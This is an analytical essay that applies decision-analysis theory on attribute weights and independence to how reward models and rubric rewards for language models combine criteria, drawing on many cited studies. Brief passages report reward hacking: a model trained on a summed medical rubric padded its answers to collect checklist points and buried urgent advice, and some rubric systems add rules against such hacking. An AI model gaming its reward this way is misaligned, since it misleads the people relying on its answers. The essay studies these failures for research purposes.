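Experiments have tested whether people change their weights when an attribute's range changes. Researchers often summarise the results with an index that is 0 if the weights stay the same and 1 if they change as much as the theory requires. Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three ways of eliciting weights in two experiments. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the index as 0.12 for direct questions about importance, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs. Trade-off questions had a different bias, giving the most important attribute more weight than the other methods did.

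Von Nitzsch and Weber also found too little adjustment in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, with an average index of 0.34. The shortfall was smaller when they derived weights by regression than when people stated ratios directly.

Monat illustrates the effect of partial adjustment with a choice among cars priced from $15,900 to $16,100. Price has a weight of 0.7, while fuel economy, performance and style have 0.1 each. If the analyst rescales each attribute to run from 0 to 10 without adjusting the weights, the cheapest car beats the most expensive by 7.0 to 3.0, although it saves only $200 and is worst on everything else. Full adjustment cuts the weight of price to 0.18, and the most expensive car wins easily. But with an index of 0.62, about what Fischer found for swing weights, the weight of price falls only to 0.51, and the cheapest car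 still wins by 5.1 to 4.9. Monat designed the example to produce an error and acknowledges that under-adjustment often doesn't change the final choice.

Monat's own solution is to use ordinary importance weights, without adjustment, and fix the ends of each scale at the worst and best levels the person can imagine, whatever the current options are. This works only if the scale matches the range people have in mind when they say how important something is. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, concluded from two experiments that people seem to picture a plausible range and are unwilling to change their weights when the options change slightly. Someone who gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 is probably not picturing a response in which every statement is false. If they are picturing responses that are 90 to 100% accurate, a scale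 from 0 to 100% misrepresents their judgment.

### What happens when one criterion becomes three

Weights also depend on how finely each objective is split into attributes. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight attributes that belonged to three objectives. Some saw one attribute for each objective, while others saw four, five or six attributes in all. People gave significantly more weight to objectives described in more detail. The researchers called this an overweighting bias and suggested that detail makes an objective easier to notice and recall. The bias appeared with several weighting methods, though it was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived weights from overall judgments.

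Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that averages over large groups say little about any individual. If half a group gives an attribute a weight of 0.9 and the other half gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, which nobody chose. Averages therefore tend towards even weights, and when weights are even, an objective gets more total weight if it has more attributes. A later experiment, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001), found that dividing an attribute could lower its weight as well as raise it. One proposed explanation is that people mostly report the attributes' order of importance. Suppose someone gives two attributes 100 and 50 points, so the second has a third of the weight. If the analyst splits the second into two parts and the person gives them 50 and 40, because both still rank below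 the first, their combined share rises to 47%.

Jacobi and Hobbs's *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* tries to correct for the bias. It assumes that people start with equal weights and adjust them towards what they really think, but stop too soon. In a flat list of five attributes, everyone would start from 0.2 each, while in a tree with two main branches they would start from 0.5 for each branch. Employees of an electric utility weighted the environmental and economic effects of expansion plans twice, once with a flat list and once with a tree. The differences fitted the assumption, and a model based on it could then estimate the weights each person would have reached without the bias. But this correction assumes that people have settled weights to recover. If they form their preferences while answering, the list or tree may have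 helped to shape them.

These experiments tested people weighting attributes for a decision, so we can only infer by analogy that people who assign points to a rubric for AI responses have the same bias. But when all items get equal points, splitting an objective into more items increases its share of the reward. If a rubric has three objectives with one item each, each objective gets a third of the reward. If the rubric's author splits one objective into three items and gives all five items equal points, that objective gets three fifths and the others get one fifth each, even if the author thinks all three matter equally.

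*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two responses to a question about longer opening hours. One explains the benefits and drawbacks. The other is less informative but wins because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), in which language models playing different roles write criteria separately, removes exact duplicates for this reason but keeps similar criteria. Keeping them is reasonable, because something that several roles independently ask for may really be important, but it makes the weight depend on how many roles happened to mention it.

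Another approach is to lower the weights of criteria whose verdicts tend to agree. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* estimates these correlations from responses without human labels. With GPT-4o as the judge, the method picked the better response in 73.3% of pairs on JudgeBench, compared with 70.0% for equal weights and 72.4% for weights assigned by a language model. The test has only 350 pairs, so the method beat the model-assigned weights by about three pairs, though the order was the same on a much larger test. Correlated criteria also aren't always redundant. The British guidance warns against dropping them unless one clearly causes the other, because good responses may have several separate merits at once.

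### Where reward models get their weights

Developers set weights in several ways, few of which involve asking about ranges. One way to compare the methods is to imagine multiplying every accuracy score by ten without changing the responses.

| Source of the weights | Effect of multiplying accuracy scores by ten |
|---|---|
| Regression on people's overall choices | Refitting cuts the weight to a tenth, so the ranking stays the same |
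| A network trained on overall choices to set the weights | Retraining can compensate in the same way |
| Points for yes-or-no criteria | None, because a verdict can only be 0 or 1 |
| Points or hand-set weights applied to graded scores | Accuracy counts ten times as much |
| Fixed weights on scores normalised within each group of responses | None, but accuracy's influence depends on the spread within the group |

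Regression finds the weights that best predict which response people chose. *REMOR* (2025), which presents a system that writes peer reviews of scientific papers, fitted a Bradley-Terry model to people's choices of the better review, with a score for each aspect of the review as input. Each weight is fitted per unit of its score, so it automatically accounts for that score's scale. This is not quite true if the fit also penalises large weights, as one version of REMOR did, because the penalty depends on the scores' units.

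In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a small network, called a gate, to set ArmoRM's 19 weights. The gate takes the prompt as input and outputs weights that add up to 1, so safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a mathematics problem. It learned the weights from overall choices, so it too fits them to the scales of the scores. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench with some older test sets included, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model it was built from, but the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the gate from that of the attributes.

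Hand-set weights are more prone to the problem. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives a language model instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", without saying what range of harm or help the percentages refer to. An 80% weight on harmlessness could mean refusing every slightly risky question or only the worst ones.

A yes-or-no criterion does have a range, from failing it to meeting it, so asking how important it is comes closer to a swing question. Yang, Pan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 which criterion mattered more in every pair from a rubric, then turned the answers into weights with a calculation from the analytic hierarchy process. On six tests, these weights raised accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points over equal weights. Asking the model for all the weights at once helped less, and on two tests it did worse than equal weights. The researchers chose some settings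 separately for each test, which may overstate the method's benefit, but the weights also helped in training. A small model trained with them won 23.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval after a correction for length, compared with 19.1% for one trained with equal weights.

Many judges give graded scores instead, and the range effect can be measured in those scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* scores responses by how much more likely a judge model is to answer "yes" than "no" for a criterion. It defines a criterion's *gain* as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. A criterion's real influence is its weight times its gain, so with equal weights, a criterion with a gain of 30 counts three times as much as one with a gain of 10. With Mistral-7B as the judge, gains averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

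Decision analysis would suggest rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain. The researchers did this exactly, using the true labels, and the rankings got worse. The share of response groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on a harder one. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the random errors in that criterion's scores. The analogy with human weights fails because the gain reflects how firmly the judge tells the two cases apart, not how much the improvement is worth.

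Limiting extreme scores worked better. The researchers clipped every score to a range estimated from the current group of responses, which raised the shares to 77.2% and 16.1%. Training a model on these rewards increased its score on a writing test from 43.3 to 52.2, compared with only 45.8 without clipping.

They also tried the importance weights supplied with one dataset. The weights lowered the share of correctly ordered groups in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two. This is weak evidence against importance weights, because the correct order was based on the number of criteria each response met, counting each criterion equally.

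Automatic normalisation can reintroduce the error for responses A and B. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that if several rewards are added together before this step, those on large scales can dominate the total. *GDPO* (2026) therefore normalises each reward separately before adding them, but this makes each reward's range depend on which responses are in the group. If A and B are the only two, the better one on each attribute gets +1 and the other gets −1. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A wins by 0.4 to −0.4, and it would win by the same margin if it were only 0.01 percentage points more accurate.

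Real groups are larger, so the sizes of the gaps don't vanish completely, but *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) still describes separate normalisation as a form of implicit weighting. Dividing by the spread can do harm even with a single reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out this step improved the quality and variety of responses when the reward came from a Bradley-Terry-style model. When the responses in a group are almost equally good, most of the spread is noise, and dividing by it amplifies that noise.

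### When attributes move together

Fitted weights avoid the range problem, but they depend on which responses people compared. If two attributes always rise and fall together, as correct facts and word count might, people's choices cannot show how much each one matters. Only pairs in which each response is better on a different attribute can separate their effects.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested a milder version of this. They took responses from UltraFeedback, a large dataset with ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated choices from a formula that weighted truthfulness at 0.25 and instruction-following at 0.75. They then trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on sets of pairs in which the two qualities were correlated to different degrees. They evaluated each model on new pairs with the same correlation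 as its training data, and on others in which the response that was better on one quality tended to be worse on the other.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Even the model trained on data with no correlation did worse on pairs with opposing qualities, so correlation doesn't explain the whole drop. But the gap grew from 4.8 to 9.8 points as the correlation rose. An ordinary test on similar data would hardly have shown the problem, since accuracy there fell by less than 2 points. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so this isn't an extreme case. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the problem as a statistical difficulty that enough data could in principle overcome, because some pairs separate the two qualities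 whenever the correlation is imperfect.

Correlation between attributes can also produce strange weights. In REMOR, ordinary regression gave negative weights to some desirable aspects of a review, and the researchers constrained them to be positive. Overlap between the aspects is a common cause of this, and constraining the signs doesn't supply the missing information. In ArmoRM, most of the attribute scores rose with verbosity, so Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, chosen so that no correlation with verbosity remained on a reference dataset. This removes a bias towards padding, but it may also remove credit for useful detail that makes a response longer.

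Another problem, confounding, occurs when something about the people making the comparisons affects both what they compare and what they prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of doctors, who ask more specialised questions than other users and prefer more technical answers. A model trained on everyone's choices may link the preference for technical answers to the specialised questions instead of to the doctors. A patient who asks the same question would then get an answer written for a doctor.

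To measure the effect, they used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. Annotators judging helpfulness had mostly seen requests for assistance, and those judging harmlessness had seen attempts to provoke harmful answers. An augmented version of the dataset adds artificial labels for the missing combinations, such as how helpful a response to a provocation is. When each objective always appeared with the same type of prompt in training, all three reward models got less than 55% of the missing combinations right. Pairing each objective with both types of prompt in training helped every model. Giving the network a separate output for each objective also helped, and it helped more when training discouraged the network from encoding which objective the annotator had.

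Kobalczyk and van der Schaar think that changes to the network are of limited help, and recommend that future data collection deliberately vary one feature of a response at a time. They did not test this proposal. It closely resembles a swing question, in which the analyst improves one attribute and holds the others at their worst level. For example, a team could take a response that is 90% accurate, correct its errors without changing its length, and ask how much shorter the original would have to be for people to like it as much as the corrected version.

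## When attribute scores may be added together

Adding weighted attribute scores assumes that a gain on one attribute is always worth the same, however good or bad the response is in other respects. Knowing how much each attribute counts doesn't show that this assumption holds. Decision analysts ask the person whose preferences they are eliciting about it before choosing a formula. Reward-learning teams mostly add the scores without asking, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* describes summing or averaging as the default for rubric rewards.

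### Four kinds of independence

Preferential independence means that trade-offs among some attributes do not depend on the levels of the others. To test it, an analyst finds two options a person likes equally, changes a third attribute by the same amount in both, and asks whether the person still likes them equally. Suppose an annotator likes a 300-word answer with two worked examples exactly as much as a 200-word answer with one, when both are accurate. If both answers instead rest on the same false claim, the second example reinforces the mistake, and the annotator will probably prefer the shorter answer. The trade-off between detail and length then depends on accuracy, so preferential independence fails. Abbas gives an everyday example, in which the thickness of peanut butter someone wants in a sandwich depends on the thickness of the jelly.

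Utility independence means that preferences among gambles on one attribute do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. To test it, the analyst asks for the certainty equivalent of the same gamble twice, once with the other attributes at their worst levels and once with them at their best. Suppose an answer has an even chance of being 80% or 100% accurate. If it cites sources, readers can catch its mistakes, and an annotator might find the gamble as good as a sure 90%. Without sources, the annotator might settle for a sure 85%. The annotator prefers more accuracy in both cases but is more averse to risk without sources, so utility independence fails. Utility independence implies preferential independence for the same attributes, because a sure outcome is a gamble with one possible result (Keeney, 1976, *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*), but preferential independence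 does not imply utility independence.

Additive independence is stricter still. It requires that preferences among gambles depend only on each attribute's own probabilities, not on how the attributes occur together. To test for it, an analyst can offer two coin-tosses. The first gives either a response that is both helpful and harmless or a response that is neither. The second gives either a helpful but harmful response or a harmless but useless one. Both offer an even chance of helpfulness and an even chance of harmlessness, so additive independence requires indifference between them. A team that can only use responses with both qualities would choose the first, because the second never produces one.

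Difference independence means that an improvement on one attribute counts as equally large whatever the levels of the others. The analyst tests this by describing the same improvement in two settings and asking whether it is bigger in one. Adding clear comments to a program that crashes on its first line is a much smaller improvement than adding them to a program that works, so the condition fails in this case. Some theorists distrust the analyst's question because no choice reveals how large an improvement is. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) reports that the economist Mark Machina said he would respond by asking what the question meant.

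### Which condition allows which formula

| What the person's answers show | What the analyst may use |
|---|---|
| Every set of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest (three or more attributes) | An additive value function, if its curves come from trade-offs between attributes |
| The same, plus difference independence for one attribute | An additive value function whose curves come from rating each attribute separately |
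| One attribute is utility independent, and every pair that includes it is preferentially independent (three or more attributes) | A utility function that is either additive or multiplicative |
| Additive independence | An additive utility function |

Separate ratings also need a basic property that Smith and Dyer call difference consistency. If someone prefers option A to option B, moving to A from a worse option C must count as a bigger improvement than moving to B from C.

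An additive value function is enough to pick the best of several finished responses, but training uses the reward as a utility function. Adding attribute scores to get the reward therefore assumes additive independence, the most demanding condition in the table, even if the team hasn't thought about gambles.

The multiplicative form makes weaker demands. *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, which Keeney published in 1974, shows that an analyst needs only as many assumptions as there are attributes. Each assumption concerns either a trade-off between two attributes or gambles on one, so a decision-maker can reasonably judge whether it holds. Keeney's first application had six attributes and concerned the development of Mexico City's airports. The formula is

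1 + k·u(x) = (1 + k·k₁·u₁(x₁)) × (1 + k·k₂·u₂(x₂)) × … × (1 + k·kₙ·uₙ(xₙ))

Here u(x) is the overall utility, and each uᵢ is the curve for one attribute, running from 0 to 1. Each scaling constant kᵢ is the overall utility of having that attribute at its best level and all the others at their worst. The constant k describes how the attributes interact, and the scaling constants determine its value. If the scaling constants add up to 1, k is zero and an ordinary weighted sum replaces the product. Otherwise, k is positive if they add up to less than 1 and between −1 and 0 if they add up to more.

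### Helpfulness and harmlessness

With two attributes, each must be utility independent of the other, and the formula multiplies out to

u = k₁·u₁ + k₂·u₂ + k·k₁·k₂·u₁·u₂

The last term is the interaction. A response with the best level of both attributes must have a utility of 1, so the coefficient of the interaction is 1 − k₁ − k₂.

Suppose an analyst asks a team about a response that is perfectly helpful but as harmful as possible. The team considers it as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of a perfect response and a 70% chance of one that is worst on both attributes. It gives the same answer about a response that is perfectly harmless but useless. Both scaling constants are then 0.3, and the interaction constant is the remaining 0.4. A response halfway up both scales scores 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.40, while the perfectly helpful but harmful one scores 0.30. Suppose another team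 answers 60% to both questions. Its interaction constant is −0.2, so the halfway response scores 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.55, which is less than the 0.60 for the perfectly helpful but harmful one.

| Scaling constants | Interaction | Halfway on both (0.5, 0.5) | Helpful but harmful (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (additive) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

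Both teams think helpfulness and harmlessness matter equally, so asking about their weights would not reveal how they differ. The team that answered 30% (k of about 4.4) treats the attributes as complements, since each is worth more when the other is present. The team that answered 60% (k of about −0.56) treats them as substitutes, since either can largely make up for the lack of the other.

No choice of weights makes the sum match the preferences of the team that answered 30%. That team prefers the halfway response both to a helpful but harmful one and to a harmless but useless one. Any weighted sum with these curves gives the halfway response 0.5. The sum would rank it above both of the others only if helpfulness and harmlessness each had a weight below 0.5, which is impossible because the weights must add up to 1.

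### The tests at Woodward-Clyde

Keeney's interview with Keshavan Nair at Woodward-Clyde shows what an analyst does when the tests fail. In 1972 the firm's planning committee had simply assumed an additive value function. Keeney objected that the committee had set weights without considering the attributes' ranges, that a value function couldn't rank policies with uncertain results, and that the additive form didn't help identify overlapping objectives. He and Nair asked whether the trade-offs between any two of the twelve attributes depended on the levels of the other ten. They seemed not to, with three exceptions.

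One attribute was the firm's ability to attract investment from its shareholders, all of whom were senior staff. It was meant to show whether they wanted to invest and whether they could afford to. During the tests, the committee realised that retained earnings already covered how desirable investing was, and that base pay and incentive pay covered whether shareholders had the means, so it dropped the attribute.

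Another arose when Keeney and Nair considered splitting base pay into three attributes, one each for senior principals, for junior principals and associates, and for candidates to become associates. The amount of retained earnings worth giving up to raise the candidates' pay depended on what the other two groups were getting. If those groups had received large increases, fairness made it worth giving up more to bring the candidates up to a comparable level. Trade-offs between the pay of any two groups didn't depend on the third group's pay, so Keeney and Nair could have built a small additive value function for pay alone. They kept a single pay attribute because it was simpler and they thought the committee could consider fairness when judging it.

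The third exception was mild. Incentive pay rewards effort beyond what the job requires and base pay rewards competent ordinary work, but their purposes overlap somewhat, so trade-offs involving incentive pay depended slightly on base pay. After much checking, Keeney and Nair accepted independence as a reasonable approximation. They also merged two retirement plan attributes, contributions and investment returns, into the plan's annual growth, because both served the same aim. That left ten attributes, and Nair judged every pair to be preferentially independent of the rest.

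Retained earnings passed the test for utility independence, as did several others that Keeney tested as a check. The utility function therefore had to be either additive or multiplicative. Trade-off questions gave the relative sizes of the scaling constants. For example, Nair thought raising retained earnings from nothing to 3% was as good as raising the retirement plan's growth from its worst level to its best. Since 3% scored 0.66 on his earnings curve, the retirement plan's constant was 0.66 times that of retained earnings.

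The absolute sizes of the constants depended on one more question, which Keeney called difficult. Nair had to compare having retained earnings at 8% and the other nine attributes at their worst levels with a gamble that would put all ten at either their best or their worst. By trial and error, Nair decided that the two options were equally good when the gamble had a 0.67 chance of the best outcome. This made the constant for retained earnings 0.67 and the one for the retirement plan 0.44. All ten constants added up to 4.505.

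An additive function needs constants that add up to 1, but Nair's added up to 4.505, so his preferences were far from additive. With the same trade-offs, he would have had to answer about 0.15 instead of 0.67 for an additive function to fit. Ten constants with that sum put k between −1 and about −0.997, so the attributes could substitute for one another almost as much as the formula allows. Moving the retirement plan from its worst level to its best added 0.44 when everything else was at its worst, but raised the total only from 0.67 to about 0.82 when retained earnings were already at 8%. If every attribute were at the level its own curve scored as 0.5, the overall utility would be at least 0.92, whereas a weighted sum would give 0.5.

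These attributes are substitutes in the usual sense of the word, although Keeney wrote that such a low k showed high complementarity. The committee explained that a firm with high earnings can "take care of" its other problems if it has the right policies. This was less true over longer periods, and Nair's answer fell from 0.75 for attributes describing a single year to 0.67 for three-year averages.

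The size of k depends almost entirely on that one answer, which was about a kind of firm nobody had ever seen, one with excellent earnings and nothing else in its favor. But even a much lower answer, such as 0.3, would have been double what an additive function required.

### Separate ratings that add up wrongly

Smith and Dyer describe a problem that can arise even when preferential independence holds completely. Imagine someone who values a life according to its quality, its length and how much they can consume. Quality, q, runs from 0.2 to 1, where 1 is perfect health, and length, l, runs from 0 to 50 years. This person's true value function is

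v = q × √l × u(c)

where u(c) depends only on consumption. Trade-offs between any two attributes never depend on the third, so an additive value function exists. Taking logarithms produces it, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

An analyst who doesn't know this function asks the person which level of quality is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1. With length and consumption held fixed, value rises in proportion to quality, so the natural answer is 0.6. The analyst asks about the other attributes in the same way and gets a curve for each one. A weighted sum of these curves may rank options wrongly.

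For example, suppose consumption is the same throughout and quality and length get equal weights. Six months in perfect health scores 1 for quality and 0.1 for length, an average of 0.55. Twelve and a half years at a quality of 0.6 scores 0.5 on both, an average of 0.50. So the six months get the higher score, although the longer life is three times as good under the true function. Other weights would correct this example but create errors elsewhere, because the curves have the wrong shape.

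To get the right shape, the analyst has to ask how much of another attribute the person would give up. Starting from 50 years, this person would give up 40 to raise quality from 0.2 to about 0.447, and starting from 50 years again, would give up 40 to raise it from 0.447 to 1. So 0.447 is the halfway point that an additive function needs. The person answered 0.6 to a different question, about the size of improvements. That answer would have been safe to use if the attributes had been difference independent, but this person values better health more when there are more years to enjoy it.

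Finding 0.447 requires two simultaneous judgments of indifference, which Smith and Dyer consider very hard for most people. They know of only one application of the full method, and it isn't clear that its participants thought about the other attribute. Most practitioners rate attributes separately, often without mentioning that this assumes difference independence. Smith and Dyer also consider replacing ratings with the amount of money a person would pay for each improvement. This makes the questions more concrete, but adding the amounts requires the same assumption.

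### Summed ratings in reward models

The same thing can happen whenever a team adds up separate ratings from annotators. The annotators for HelpSteer2 rated each response on five attributes, but nobody asked them how much coherence they would give up for more correctness. A team that adds these ratings assumes that raising coherence from 2 to 3 improves a wrong answer as much as it improves a right one. That seems unlikely, because a wrong answer that reads smoothly is hardly better than one that doesn't, and may be more misleading.

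Fitting the weights to people's overall choices only partly helps, because it rescales each attribute's curve without changing its shape, and the quality-of-life example needed a different shape. ArmoRM's gate has a similar limitation. It sets new weights for each prompt but still adds the attributes, so for a given prompt, extra coherence raises the score as much in a wrong answer as in a right one. A team could instead fit one model to the ratings, another to their logarithms and a third that includes products of ratings, then compare how well they predict new choices.

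*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) made this kind of comparison using scores from ten AI judges. A simple average of the scores explained about half of the variance in preferences, and learned combinations predicted preferences better. But a learned combination can outperform an average through better weights or curves alone, even if the attributes don't interact. The preferences also came from simulated personas, so this is weak evidence about people.

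Yes-or-no criteria have only two levels, so they have no curves to get wrong, but they can still depend on one another. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) argues that a flat sum treats a rubric as an unordered checklist. If one criterion asks for the correct diagnosis and another asks for a suitable dose, a response with the wrong diagnosis can still earn points for the dose. The paper's method builds a graph of the dependencies for each prompt and adjusts the scores accordingly. In decision-analytic terms, the graph records where preferential independence fails.

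### Rewards that favour balance

Some teams still add the scores but transform each one first. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) argues that with a plain sum, several slightly good scores can offset one terrible score, and training wastes effort on raising scores that are already satisfactory. It instead transforms the scores using a curve from economics that is steep at low levels and flat at high ones.

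Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive such a curve from the Bradley-Terry model. They call a response "good" on an attribute if people would prefer it to a reference response on that attribute. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Bradley-Terry scores are log-odds, so relative to the reference the first response scores 2.2 + 2.2 and the second scores −0.2 + 4.6. Both total 4.4, so the two responses tie under a raw sum.

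Their replacement reward is the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference, log σ(r − r_ref), where σ is the logistic function. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 for the lopsided one. Each product is the probability that a response is good on both attributes if people's judgments of the two are statistically independent, which Wang and colleagues state as an assumption. The assumption fails if an annotator's overall impression influences every rating, as research on marking suggests.

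The new curve also reduces the incentive for pointless improvements. With a drift penalty of standard strength, raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes the response about ten times as attractive under the raw score, but only 1.01 times as attractive under the transformed one.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, comparing the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores. A response counted as a success only if it beat the starting model's median on both attributes, as judged by a larger reward model. The transformed sum did better, both in training and when picking the best of up to 191 responses. It also did better when the model had barely drifted from its starting point, where reward hacking is unlikely, so at least part of the gain probably came from favouring balance. However,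 the measure of success required both qualities at once, which is what the transformed sum is designed to produce, and the experiment doesn't show that people would accept that standard.

The reward that Wang and colleagues describe as a logical "and" is a sum of one curve per attribute, so it is additive as a utility function. Suppose there are two attributes, and a good level of either means a 0.9 chance of beating the reference while a bad level means 0.1. A coin toss between a response that is good on both attributes and one that is good on neither then has an average reward of −2.41, the same as a coin toss between a response that is good only on the first and one that is good only on the second. The reward favors balanced responses only because each curve is steeper at low levels. Their derivation concerns which responses a model should produce under a drift penalty and doesn't address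 people's preferences between gambles.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety training that OpenAI used for GPT-5, in which the reward is a true product. One reward model scores a response's safety from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the two scores are multiplied. This is the extreme case of Keeney's formula, in which neither attribute is worth anything alone and the interaction has a coefficient of 1. If a good level scores 0.9 and a bad one 0.1, a coin toss between a response that is both safe and helpful and one that is neither has an average reward of 0.41. A coin toss between a response that is only safe and one that is only helpful averages 0.09.

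The stated aim was to make responses as helpful as possible within the limits of a safety policy, but multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores doesn't quite enforce those limits. A borderline response that scores 0.5 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness gets a reward of 0.45, while a fully safe response that scores 1.0 and 0.4 gets 0.40. The reward rules out a response completely only when its safety score is zero.

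Yuan and colleagues also broadened what counts as helpful. When a full answer would be dangerous, the model can still earn a high reward by explaining its refusal and offering safe alternatives. Keeney and Nair similarly redefined attributes that failed their tests. In Yuan and colleagues' controlled experiment, the new training produced safer responses than refusal training did on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. Responses to malicious requests were about as safe, and the model was more helpful overall. The two models differed in their whole approach to safety training, so the experiment doesn't show whether multiplying the scores worked better than adding them would have.

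### Criteria that can cancel the reward

Safety can also act as a constraint, so a response must pass a threshold before its other merits count. Several recent rubric systems work this way. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the rubric score by a pass or fail on each of its rules against reward hacking, so breaking one rule reduces the whole reward to zero. *RUBAS* (2026), which concerns the safety of AI agents, penalizes the violation of a non-negotiable criterion on only one dimension of the rubric, then takes a weighted average across dimensions as usual.

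In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward is zero if a response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or only partly satisfies two of them. Under a veto like this, no improvement elsewhere can compensate. That suits a rule that a response either breaks or doesn't, but it works less well for graded scores, because a drop from 0.50 to 0.49 on one essential criterion can reduce the reward to zero. A judge's mistake on that criterion can also change the reward drastically.

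*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the clearest evidence that adding scores can do harm. It kept the criteria fixed and changed only how they were combined. It trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions with rubric rewards, then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria of the kind used in training, and appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that doctors had written and agreed on. An AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied both sets of criteria.

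| How the reward combined the criteria | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups in which every criterion must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage and cut appropriateness by more than half. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the resulting model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text. The researchers attributed this to the sum, which can reward reminding a patient to drink water as much as correctly deciding whether they need emergency care, even though the reminder is far easier. Before any training, they edited answers to 300 medical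 cases and measured how the summed reward changed. Naming an extra checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

Grouping criteria changes how much each one adds to the reward. Suppose three criteria share 30% of the reward. In a sum with equal weights, raising the chance of meeting one of them by 10 percentage points always adds 0.01 to the expected reward. If the response earns that 30% only by meeting all three, the same improvement adds 0.0075 when it has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the others, and about 0.024 when those chances are 90%. The criteria therefore act as complements, because improving on one adds more when the response is likely to meet the others. The group scores are still added together, so good performance on one group can make up for failure on another.

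Other explanations fit the results less well. Shortening the answers by 42% left appropriateness at 27.1, and changing the weights left it at 25.3. All-or-nothing scoring wasn't essential, since giving partial credit for each group did about as well as the full method. Putting every criterion into one group also matched the full method's appropriateness, but it lowered coverage. In about two thirds of the batches, every response then received the same reward, so those batches provided no training signal.

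None of the methods restored appropriateness to its level before training. A weighted sum isn't always harmful, since appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. A better formula also can't fully make up for poor criteria. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, and recovering 7.5 required rewriting them.

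### Do people judge additively?

These results show how a language model responds to a sum, not how people combine attributes in their own judgments. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) studied people's judgments by having them choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. In one study, 15 people saw each patient's number of dependents, expected years of life gained, daily alcoholic drinks and past crimes. In another, 40 people saw a different set of attributes that included time on the waiting list and obesity.

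Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person. Their framework includes an axiom under which the effect of changing two features follows from the effects of changing each one alone, so the model is a sum of curves. For the real participants, they used a looser version that lets one feature alter how the others count. It predicted 90% of new choices correctly in both studies, while logistic regression, which adds weighted features, predicted 90% and 89% correctly.

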